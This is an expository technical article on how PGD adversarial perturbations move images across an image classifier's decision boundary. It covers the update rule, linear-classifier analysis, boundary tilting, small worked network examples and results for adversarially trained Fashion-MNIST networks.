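# How PGD Perturbations Push Natural Images Across a Classifier's Decision Boundary, and Defences That Alter the Perturbed Input

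## What PGD does to an image

Projected gradient descent (PGD) alters an image so that a classifier, a program that sorts images into a fixed set of classes, gives it the wrong label. It starts from a natural image, meaning an unaltered one that the classifier labels correctly, and changes it in many small steps. Each step moves the pixels in the direction that raises the classifier's error, while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value, called the perturbation budget (ε). A common budget for colour photographs is 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale, a change most people would not notice. Researchers use PGD mainly to test classifiers, and they report the robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under that attack and budget.

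PGD raises the questions of why such a small perturbation budget can move an image into another class, and whether changing the image again before classification can undo the perturbation.

### Points, scores and the boundary

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, so it is a point in a space with 784 coordinates. Colour images have three values per pixel, so the 32-by-32 photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, are points with 3,072 coordinates. Software usually divides the stored values by 255 so that each coordinate lies between 0 and 1. Changing an image moves its point. From here on, "pixel" means one coordinate.

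The two usual measures of a perturbation's size are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ∞ budget keeps the perturbed image within a box centred on the original, while an ℓ2 budget keeps it within a ball. The two norms can differ greatly for the same perturbation. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by 8/255, the ℓ∞ norm is about 0.03 and the ℓ2 norm is about 1.74.

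The classifier computes one score per class from the pixel values and assigns the label with the highest score. The softmax formula, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), turns the scores z into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where y is the true class. Suppose the true class has a score of 4 and the other two classes have scores of 2 and 1. The true class gets a probability of 0.84, and the loss is 0.17. If the scores shift to 3, 3 and 1, the probability drops to 0.47 and the loss rises to 0.76.

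The margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. It is 2 in the first case and 0 in the second, where the image lies on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) describes the boundary between many classes as the union of the surfaces that separate each pair, each with one dimension fewer than the space of images. An adversarial example is a point near the original image but on the other side of the boundary.

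### The update

Training a classifier keeps the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes, describe the attack as the reverse, in which the weights stay fixed and the attacker adjusts the input to raise the loss. The attacker's gradient has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel grew brighter. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a network, computes this gradient as easily as the one for the weights.

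Write x₀ for the natural image, xₜ for the image after t steps, L for the loss and α for the step size. One step of PGD under an ℓ∞ budget is

xₜ₊₁ = clip( Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) ) )

where ∇ₓ L is the gradient with respect to the pixels, Π returns the nearest point within the budget around x₀, and clip cuts off any value below 0 or above 1.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the gradient of the cross-entropy loss as (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, where the sum runs over the wrong classes. The first term pushes the true class's score down. The remaining terms push the wrong classes' scores up, each in proportion to the probability that class already has, so the most likely wrong class usually gets the largest push.

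Taking the sign of the gradient keeps each entry's direction and discards its size, which suits a per-pixel limit. For a small change δ, the loss rises by roughly Σ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient's entry for pixel i. If no δᵢ may exceed α in size, this sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full α in the direction given by the sign of gᵢ, including pixels that barely affect the loss. (Under an ℓ2 limit, the best small step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length.) Taking the sign also makes the step size independent of the gradient's size. However, the rule differs from textbook gradient ascent, and *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that it can fail to converge even on well-behaved convex problems.

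Projection keeps the perturbation within the budget ε. For the ℓ∞ norm, it moves any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε back to the nearest allowed value. For the ℓ2 norm, it shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer than that. Both limits are measured from the natural image at every step, so taking more steps does not increase the maximum perturbation. The final clip keeps each pixel's brightness within the valid range from black to white.

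With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255, a pixel at 0.50 whose gradient stays positive moves to 0.508, 0.516, 0.524 and then 0.531, its upper limit. A fifth step would take it to 0.539, but projection returns it to 0.531 and keeps it there while the gradient's sign stays the same. If the sign flips, the pixel moves back to 0.524 on the next step. A nearly white pixel at 0.99 has less room, and clipping stops it at 1 on the second step.

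The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) would have moved the first pixel straight to 0.531. It uses the whole budget in a single step, x₀ + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x₀, y)), so it relies only on the gradient at the natural image. That is enough if the gradient keeps its direction throughout the box, but in a deep network it generally does not, so PGD recomputes it after each small step. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports results for both attacks on a CIFAR-10 network that the team had trained to resist PGD. With a budget of 8/255, the network correctly classified 56.1% of test images under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps.

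Most versions of PGD begin with a random start, in which the attacker shifts each pixel by a random amount within the budget before taking the first step. Different starting points may lead to different local maxima of the loss, so attackers often restart several times and keep the result that is worst for the classifier on each image. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) gives a typical recipe of three random starts with twenty steps from each, where each step is a quarter of the budget.

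Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images and found that the runs ended at widely separated points with very similar losses, which suggests that one run is usually about as good as another. But small differences in loss still matter for some images. On their resistant network for handwritten digits, going from one start to twenty, with forty steps per run, lowered robust accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also reports higher attack success rates with three starts on all four of its image datasets.

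### Origins

Gradient-based attacks on classifiers are older than the interest in deep networks' weaknesses. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which dates from 2013, used them against support vector machines and neural networks. In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that deep image classifiers fail on changes that people can barely see. They used a general-purpose optimiser, L-BFGS, to look for the smallest ℓ2 change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and found a suitable change for every image they tried. Random noise strong enough to make digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while perturbations about a sixteenth as large, computed for the network, left none. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and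 Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slower search with the single step of FGSM. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated that step at a size of one brightness level and clipped the result each time. Their "basic iterative method" is PGD without the random start; for a budget of 8 levels they ran it for ten steps. Mądry and colleagues identified the procedure in 2017 as projected gradient descent on the negative of the loss, which means that it increases the loss itself. They added the random starts and made the attack the core of adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from images perturbed against it, with their true labels.

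### Crossing early and stopping short

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the nearest image with another label, and such a search ends close to the decision boundary. PGD is instead designed to increase the loss, so Chan (2020), in the Purdue University lecture *Max-loss attack and regularized attack*, classes it and FGSM as maximum-loss attacks rather than minimum-distance ones. The PGD update does not take the boundary into account, and the image can cross it at any step or not at all.

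On ordinary classifiers, PGD tends to push images across the decision boundary early. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked an undefended ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer network, on photographs from the ImageNet collection. With a budget of 4/255 and steps of 1/255, the median image needed three steps to cross. Three such steps from the natural image can change a pixel by at most 3/255, so at least half of the images that crossed did so before any pixel reached its limit. The attack normally still runs all the steps it was set. Doldo and colleagues note that the standard PGD code in three popular software libraries never checks whether the label has changed.

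The extra steps take the image deeper into the wrong class. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two classes of points under a ten-step attack. By steps six to ten, the perturbed points lie well past the boundary, among the natural points of the other class. Zhang and colleagues thought this harmed training and proposed stopping PGD when the image crosses the boundary or shortly after. The classifier mislabels images from both the full and the shortened attack, but an image from the full attack may need a much larger change to return to the correct class.

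PGD can also finish with the label unchanged, sometimes because there is no decision boundary within the budget. Doldo and colleagues found that the image then often ends up in a cycle on the surface of the box, for instance jumping back and forth between the same two points. The loss is still rising towards points outside the box, but the fixed step overshoots each time and projection returns the image to the surface. Because the next step depends only on the current image, an image that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same loop for ever.

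In other cases a crossing exists but PGD misses it, sometimes because the gradient vanishes. When a classifier gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the pixel does not move. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 classifier for which this happened at almost every pixel, so PGD barely worked and the classifier looked robust. When they divided all its scores by a constant, which cannot change any label, the same attack gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

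The other cause is the objective. With two classes, the loss equals log(1 + exp(−margin)), so raising the loss always lowers the margin. With more classes, both can rise together. Suppose that the probabilities of the true class and two rivals go from 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The loss rises from 0.69 to 0.92, as the attack intends, but the margin, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two highest probabilities, also grows from 0.11 to 0.29, so the image has moved away from the boundary. In a ten-class problem, an image with a loss between log 2 (0.69) and log 10 (2.30) may be classified correctly or incorrectly.

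An attacker can avoid this mismatch by maximising the negative of the margin instead. Croce and Hein call this the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner, who introduced it. The CW loss is positive exactly when the label is wrong. Croce and Hein tried both objectives on 43 classifiers trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. For the fixed-step version of PGD that most often did best, average robust accuracy was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the CW loss. On average, the cross-entropy attack failed to find a crossing that existed within the budget for at least four images in every hundred. Robust accuracy under PGD is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because an image that survives may have no crossing within the budget, or the attack may have moved it in the wrong direction.

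## A linear classifier of handwritten digits

For a linear classifier, simple algebra shows exactly when an attacker can push an image across the decision boundary. One example is a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. It multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a fixed weight wᵢ, adds up the products and adds a constant b to get the score w·x + b, where w·x = Σ wᵢxᵢ. A positive score means 3, a negative score means 7, and the images with a score of zero form a flat decision boundary. The margin m is the score for an image of a 3 and the negated score for an image of a 7. Logistic regression, a standard way to train such a classifier, chooses the weights that minimise the two-class cross-entropy loss, log(1 + exp(−m)).

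### The largest drop in the margin

Suppose the image is a 3. A perturbation δ changes its margin by w·δ = Σ wᵢδᵢ, whatever the image looks like. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker does best to take a full sign step, δᵢ = −ε · sign(wᵢ), which darkens each pixel with a positive weight and brightens each pixel with a negative one. Every pixel then lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ|, the most it can. The sum of the absolute weights is their ℓ1 norm, ‖w‖₁, so the lowest margin within the budget is

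m − ε‖w‖₁

The image reaches the boundary at a budget of m/‖w‖₁, so the attacker can push it across the boundary exactly when m < ε‖w‖₁. For a 7, all the signs reverse and the result is the same. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) states the condition as a guarantee that no perturbation within the budget changes the label if the margin is larger than ε‖w‖₁.

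PGD finds this worst perturbation easily. For a 3, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is −qw, where q is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class. During the attack q grows but is always positive, so the signs of the gradient never change and every step moves each pixel in the same direction. FGSM therefore reaches the same point in one step. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) runs PGD on a logistic regression for 0s and 1s and writes every update with the gradient at the original image, which makes no difference for this model. A random start only delays the attack, because a pixel that starts at the wrong end of its range has to move 2ε instead of ε.

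Under an ℓ2 budget, the best perturbation points directly against the weights, δ = −εw/‖w‖₂, and lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂. The image therefore crosses the boundary when m < ε‖w‖₂, which means that ε exceeds m/‖w‖₂, the straight-line distance from the image to the boundary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 results as one rule, in which each norm on the perturbation is paired with a dual norm on the weights. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

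### A worked example

Let the image have 784 pixels and a margin of 2.0, let every weight be 0.05 or −0.05, and ignore clipping. The ℓ1 norm of the weights is 784 × 0.05 = 39.2. The image therefore reaches the boundary at a budget of 2.0/39.2 = 0.051, or 13 levels on the 0–255 scale. With a budget of 0.1 and a step of 0.025, each step of PGD lowers the margin by 0.025 × 39.2 = 0.98:

| Steps taken | Change to each pixel | Margin | Probability of the true class |
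|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 1.02 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.075 | −0.94 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.100 | −1.92 | 0.13 |

The third step crosses the boundary, and the fourth uses up the budget.

The attack can succeed even if some of the signs are wrong. At the full budget, each pixel lowers the margin by 0.005 if it moves in the right direction and raises it by the same amount if it doesn't, so the image crosses the decision boundary once more than 592 of the 784 pixels, about 76%, move in the right direction. With a larger budget, a smaller share would be enough.

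### Why random noise does so little

Suppose instead that each pixel independently moves up or down by 0.1 with equal probability. This noise changes every pixel as much as the finished attack does, but the resulting 784 changes of 0.005 to the margin mostly cancel. Their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.005 × √784 = 0.14, so the margin nearly always stays between 1.7 and 2.3. The image would cross the decision boundary only if the sum were more than 14 standard deviations from its mean.

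An attack changes the classifier's output more than random noise does because all its terms have the same sign. With d pixels and weights of size a, the attack's terms add up to εad. When the signs are random and independent, only the variances add, so the standard deviation is εa√d. Four times as many pixels would make the attack's effect four times as large but the noise's effect only twice as large. For weights of unequal size, the attack's effect is ε‖w‖₁ and the noise's is ε‖w‖₂. The ratio of the two is √d, here 28, when all weights have the same size, and it falls to 1 when only one pixel has a nonzero weight.

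A similar factor appears with ℓ2 distances. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that a perturbation of a linear classifier's input in a random direction must typically be about √d times as long as the shortest one that changes the label. In the example, the shortest has length 2.0/1.4 = 1.43, so a random one would need a length of around 40, more than the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, found the same √d scaling for uniform and Gaussian noise when the weights are random. But when Fawzi and colleagues let the attacker choose the best perturbation from a random subspace with 1% as many dimensions as the image, the length needed fell to about ten times the minimum.

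Guessing a good direction at random is impractical compared with PGD, which gets one from a single gradient computation. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, studied how many random sign patterns an attacker must draw before one roughly matches the gradient. For a CIFAR-10 image and a cosine similarity of 0.1 (where 1 is perfect alignment), their formula gives an upper bound of about 15 trillion draws for an even chance, though a normal approximation puts the real requirement nearer 50 million.

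### Several classes

With more than two classes, each class k has its own weights wₖ and constant bₖ. The true class y leads a rival k by mₖ = (w_y − wₖ)·x + b_y − bₖ, which is again a linear function of the image, with weights w_y − wₖ. The two-class result therefore applies to each rival separately, and the smallest budget that reaches any boundary is

min over k ≠ y of mₖ / ‖w_y − wₖ‖₁

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes the region that the classifier gives the true label as a polyhedron with at most one face for each other class, and the attacker's task as finding the nearest face. Under an ℓ2 budget, the ℓ2 norm replaces the ℓ1 norm in the formula, and the best perturbation is perpendicular to that face.

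The class with the nearest decision boundary may not be the one with the second-highest score. If a rival class trails by 2.0 and the weight difference has an ℓ1 norm of 39.2, its boundary is at a budget of 0.051. If another trails by 3.0 but the weight difference has a norm of 75, its boundary is closer, at 0.040. PGD can miss the closer boundary even on a linear classifier, because the cross-entropy gradient weights rival classes by their current probabilities rather than by their distances. Those probabilities change during the attack, so the signs of the gradient can change too.

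### Threes, sevens and the linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues carried out this attack in 2014 on the 3s and 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Their logistic regression mislabelled 1.6% of these digits before the attack and 99% after one FGSM step with a budget of 0.25. A single step is already the best possible attack on such a classifier, so only about 1% of the images had a margin above 0.25‖w‖₁. The budget is large, 64 brightness levels out of 255, and the change is plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this budget was fair because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the perturbed digits.

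Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too nearly linear. If a linear classifier's n pixel weights have average size a, an attack that changes each pixel by ε changes the score by εan. This grows with the number of pixels, so many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow's group expected the same of deep networks, whose designers choose nearly linear units to make training easier. Earlier researchers had tended to blame the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples fill countless tiny pockets in the space of images, too improbable to turn up in a test set but close to every test image.

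Several results suggested that neural networks also behave almost linearly. FGSM treats the loss as linear across the whole budget, yet it raised the error of a maxout network (a network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions) to 89.4% on MNIST at the same budget. As a digit moved along the FGSM direction, the network's scores changed almost linearly. The wrong label also persisted over a wide range of perturbation sizes, which does not fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. The network's mistakes resembled those of a linear classifier too. When both mislabelled a perturbed digit, a linear softmax classifier chose the same wrong class as the network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a markedly non-linear model.

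The argument also explains why adding random noise to the training images fails as a defence. A maxout network trained on digits with random changes of +ε or −ε at each pixel still had an error of 86.2% under FGSM, because such noise hardly ever points in the harmful direction. Training a logistic regression on the worst perturbations instead is equivalent to minimising log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m)), which favours weights with a small ℓ1 norm. The benefit is limited because, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted, a linear score cannot be constant around each training image and still differ between images, whereas a network with a hidden layer can in principle do both.

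This shows that a network can be linear enough for a sign step to do great damage, but not that the boundary is close because of the number of pixels.

### The tilt of the boundary

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score also grows with the number of pixels. If we replace every pixel in the worked example with a two-by-two block of copies, give each copy the original pixel's weight and multiply the constant by four, the ℓ1 norm rises from 39.2 to 156.8 and the margin from 2.0 to 8.0, so the image still reaches the boundary at a budget of 0.051.

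Tanay and Griffin tested this with a linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. They trained it on 3s and 7s at the usual 28 by 28 pixels and again on versions enlarged to 200 by 200, with a little noise added to both. The error was 2.7% at either size. They needed ℓ2 perturbations of length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones to get 99% of the test digits mislabelled. Divided by the square root of the number of pixels, these lengths are 0.164 and 0.155, so the perturbation needed per pixel was almost the same with about fifty times as many pixels.

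They also built a linear problem with 10,000 pixels and no adversarial examples. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. To reach the decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey, a change of 0.5 per pixel. A person would also place the resulting image between the two classes.

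Their own explanation is that the boundary passes close to the images when it is tilted in the wrong direction. As a reference they took the nearest-centroid classifier, which compares an image with the average image of each class and picks the closer one. Its weights point along the line between the two averages, and its boundary cuts that line in half. Because the images hardly vary in some directions, tilting the boundary towards one of those directions changes few labels, but it can bring the boundary very near to all the images.

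Suppose two-dimensional data have a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 0.001 along the other. Tanay and Griffin calculated that rotating the boundary, so that the angle between its perpendicular and the wide axis grows from 9 to 81 degrees, relabels only 0.2% of the points. But for a point on the wide axis at distance 1 from the centre, the rotation reduces the distance to the boundary from 0.99 to 0.16.

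Overfitting can produce such a tilt. When Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images in the black-and-white problem with pure noise, a classifier with suitable regularisation (a penalty on large weights) stayed within 3 degrees of the nearest-centroid direction. Without regularisation, it tilted by 87 degrees to fit every corrupted image, and barely perceptible perturbations then changed its labels. On the 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation increased the angle from about 4 to 83 degrees, and test error was lowest somewhere in between. The most extreme case was a classifier trained after PCA whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction varies equally. Its test error was only 1.5%, but adversarial examples for the same 784-pixel images lay at a pixel distance of around 10⁻¹⁸ from the originals.

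A tilt also helps explain why the new label is wrong and not just different. Suppose the correct labels follow a linear rule with weights v. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) considers perturbations at right angles to v, which don't change the true score. Such a perturbation can still move an image across the classifier's boundary, but only if w points in a different direction from v. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a related condition for two linear rules: adversarial examples exist when the image has a larger margin under the true rule than under the classifier.

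Tanay and Griffin make a strong case that high dimension alone is not enough to cause adversarial examples. But they only conjecture that overfitting tilts the boundaries of deep networks in a similar way, and *The Dimpled Manifold Model* points out that their mathematical analysis covers only the linear case.

Dimension may still matter for networks. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues corrected the original argument in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). They noted that typical weights shrink as 1/√d as the number of inputs, d, grows, so the effect of an attack should grow as √d rather than d. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a convolutional network at each size. Accuracy on natural images stayed the same, but vulnerability rose roughly as predicted.

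This is compatible with the result for enlarged digits because the weights differ. If the weights match a real difference between the classes, the copied pixels' contributions add up in the score just as they do in the attack, and the ratio stays constant. Weights at the start of training are unrelated to the images, so the score behaves more like a random sum and grows more slowly than the change the attack causes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that strong enough regularisation removed this effect but ordinary training did not, which fits Tanay and Griffin's view that regularisation matters more than the pixel count.

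### The condition for networks

A network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but its margin has a gradient at each image, g = ∇ₓm, and for small changes g does the work of the weights. A perturbation δ changes the margin by about g·δ. To first order, then, an attacker can push an image across the decision boundary when

m < ε‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. With several classes, the same test applies to the lead over each rival. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive the matching result for the loss, which rises by about ε times the ℓ1 norm of its own gradient. The margin is the better guide to a crossing. Multiplying all the scores by a constant multiplies m and g alike and leaves the condition unchanged, whereas the gradient of the loss can vanish, as Croce and Hein found.

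The condition assumes that g is constant within the budget. FGSM and PGD do equally well on a two-class linear classifier, so *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) takes PGD's advantage on networks as a sign that they are not linear even near an image. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes the milder claim that networks are locally linear but globally non-linear. How much the non-linearity matters depends on the budget. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the size of the gradient predicted vulnerability to PGD very closely, but their budget in that experiment was 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255. For larger changes, the gradient may change direction and the boundary may curve. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore recompute the linear approximation after every step of their attack, though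 even then the attack is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

Clipping can also prevent a crossing that the condition predicts. Many pixels of a handwritten digit are fully black or fully white, and an attacker cannot darken black or brighten white. If this blocked the changes to half of the pixels in the worked example, the full budget of 0.1 would lower the margin by 1.96 instead of 3.92. The margin would then be 0.04, and the image would keep its label.

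The condition assumes a given margin and gradient. Why a trained network's gradients are so large relative to its margins depends on its training data and structure.

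## Small networks followed step by step, with and without adversarial training

On a two-class linear classifier, FGSM and PGD end at the same point because the signs of the gradient never change. A network's margin is nonlinear in the input, and a single bend is enough to make one large step miss a boundary crossing that several small steps reach.

### A margin with a bend

Let u and v be the changes to two pixels of an image, in units that make the budget 1 for each pixel. Suppose that a small network gives the image the margin

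m(u, v) = 1 − 1.1u − 0.1v + max(0, v − 0.2)

The last term is a ReLU, which outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. While v is below 0.2, brightening either pixel lowers the margin. At 0.2 the slope in v jumps from −0.1 to 0.9, so brightening that pixel beyond that point raises the margin.

FGSM relies on the slopes at the starting point. Both are negative, so it brightens both pixels by the full budget and lands on (1, 1), where the margin is 1 − 1.1 − 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.6. The image keeps its label. PGD with steps of 0.25 recomputes the slopes each time:

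| Steps taken | u | v | Slope in v | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.10 |

The first step overshoots the bend, and the second returns v to 0. v then oscillates while u rises to its limit, and the image crosses the decision boundary at the fourth step. The lowest margin within the budget is −0.12, at (1, 0.2), but PGD never reaches it with this step size. Further steps would alternate between margins of −0.075 and −0.10, a small example of the cycles that Doldo and colleagues observed.

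The first-order condition is fairly accurate here. The gradient at the start has an ℓ1 norm of 1.2, which predicts a crossing at a budget of 1/1.2 = 0.83, and the smallest budget that allows one is 0.89. FGSM, however, would need a budget of 4, because the margin along the diagonal falls by only 0.2 per unit once v has passed the bend. FGSM can therefore fail even at a large budget on an image that lies close to the boundary.

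Something similar happens in real networks. Mądry and colleagues found that some PGD perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so the net change to those images went against that gradient.

### How much one step can add

How far an attacker can trust a gradient depends on how quickly it changes. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, assume that the loss is smooth, meaning that moving the image by a distance r changes the gradient by at most βr for some constant β. If a step of ℓ2 length α starts where the gradient is g, the loss then rises by at most

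α‖g‖₂ + βα²/2

The first term is the rise if the gradient stays constant and the step follows it exactly. The second allows for the gradient changing during the step. After a distance s the gradient can have grown by βs, and these increases add up to βα²/2 over the step. Projection can only shorten the step, so the bound still holds after it. Over T steps, the loss rises by at most α times the sum of the gradients' lengths, plus Tβα²/2.

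By the same reasoning, a step of length α along the gradient raises the loss by at least α‖g‖₂ − βα²/2, provided projection doesn't alter the step. Halving the step halves the first term but quarters the second, so a short enough step always raises the loss unless the gradient is zero. If an attacker splits a budget ε into k equal steps, the total subtracted for curvature falls from βε²/2 to βε²/(2k). This is why PGD works better than FGSM when the gradient changes.

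Zou and colleagues prove their bound for ℓ2 steps. For sign steps, the same argument gives a bound of α‖g‖₁ + β′α²/2, where β′ limits the gradient's change in ℓ1 norm per unit of ℓ∞ distance. ReLU networks do not strictly meet this smoothness assumption because their slopes jump at each bend, as the slope in v does in the example.

A small bound means a particular run of PGD gains little, but the boundary can still be close. Zou and colleagues trained a six-layer network on CIFAR-10 by reinforcement learning, in which the network draws a label at random from its predicted probabilities and receives a reward when the label is right. Its accuracy under an ℓ2 version of PGD was 56%, compared with 5% for the same network after ordinary training. The gradients of the network trained by reinforcement learning were small, and successive ones often pointed in conflicting directions, so the steps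 partly cancelled out.

Other attacks still succeeded. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks assembled by Croce and Hein, includes two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. Under the version that uses cross-entropy, the two networks' accuracies were 16.7% and 15.4%. Zou and colleagues also tried a transfer attack, which computes perturbations on one network and applies them to another. Perturbations from the ordinary network cut the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy to 8%. Even PGD was much more effective when it used gradient signs. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it reduced the accuracies to 15.8% and 13.4%.

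### Signs and raw gradients

Taking the sign discards the size of each gradient entry, which is useful information in the two-pixel example. Four steps of 0.25 times the raw gradient of the margin, with u cut off at 1, end at (1, 0.1). The margin there is −0.11, slightly lower than the sign steps reach, because v moves too slowly to pass the bend.

On trained networks, sign steps usually work better than raw gradients. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255, tuning the step size separately for each kind of update. Raw gradients did better at first, with a robust accuracy of 58.7% after one step against 65.5% for signs, but had fallen behind by the fourth step. After seven steps, robust accuracy was 44.54% with raw gradients and 43.19% with signs. By then, sign steps had moved 86.9% of the pixels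 to the edge of the budget. Raw gradients had moved only 59.1% there and left many pixels close to their original values.

A raw step moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient. Pixels with large gradients soon reach their limit, where projection stops them, while pixels with small gradients hardly move. Sign steps move all pixels at the same rate, and on a linear classifier the worst perturbation uses the full budget on every pixel. Yang and colleagues support this explanation with a theorem for networks with one hidden layer, which bounds the gain from a step in terms of how much the step changes the perturbation. Because this is only an upper bound, it rules out large gains from small changes but doesn't guarantee any gain from large ones.

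Their own variant of the attack suggests that projection is also part of the problem. It keeps an unclipped running total of the raw gradients and clips only the copy fed to the network. It took 70.6% of pixels to the edge, fewer than sign steps did, but lowered robust accuracy further, to 42.88%. Sign steps beat ordinary raw steps in 15 of 19 combinations of network, dataset and budget. The unclipped variant matched or beat sign steps in all 19, though nearly always by less than one percentage point.

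### Three networks on Fashion-MNIST

Durgule recorded whole PGD runs against three copies of a small convolutional network. The images came from Fashion-MNIST, which contains 28-by-28 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The network has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and one fully connected layer. One copy had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with 20-step PGD, one at a budget of 0.1 and the other at 0.2. In adversarial training, unperturbed and perturbed images each contributed half of the loss. A budget of 0.1 is about 26 brightness levels, so these perturbations are visible.

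Durgule then attacked all 10,000 test images with 20 steps of PGD from each of three random starts:

| Training | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 0.1 gives almost no protection at 0.2. Training at 0.2 protects at both budgets and lowers clean accuracy (the share of unperturbed test images classified correctly) by only another 1.6 points.

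Durgule ran PGD at ε = 0.1 on 3,000 correctly classified images per network, with a single random start for each image. Most of the ordinary network's images were misclassified after the first update, which moves each pixel by only 0.025 but follows a random shift of up to 0.1. For the network adversarially trained at ε = 0.1, some images were misclassified early and others stayed correctly classified for many steps. For the network trained at ε = 0.2, many images stayed correctly classified through all twenty steps.

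The loss curves of the two adversarially trained networks looked similar, with final mean losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Mean loss is a poor measure of how many images have crossed the decision boundary. A mean of 0.40 could come from images that all have a loss of 0.40 and are all classified correctly, or from a set where 85% have a loss of 0.05 and 15% have a loss of 2.4, which guarantees a wrong label in a ten-class problem.

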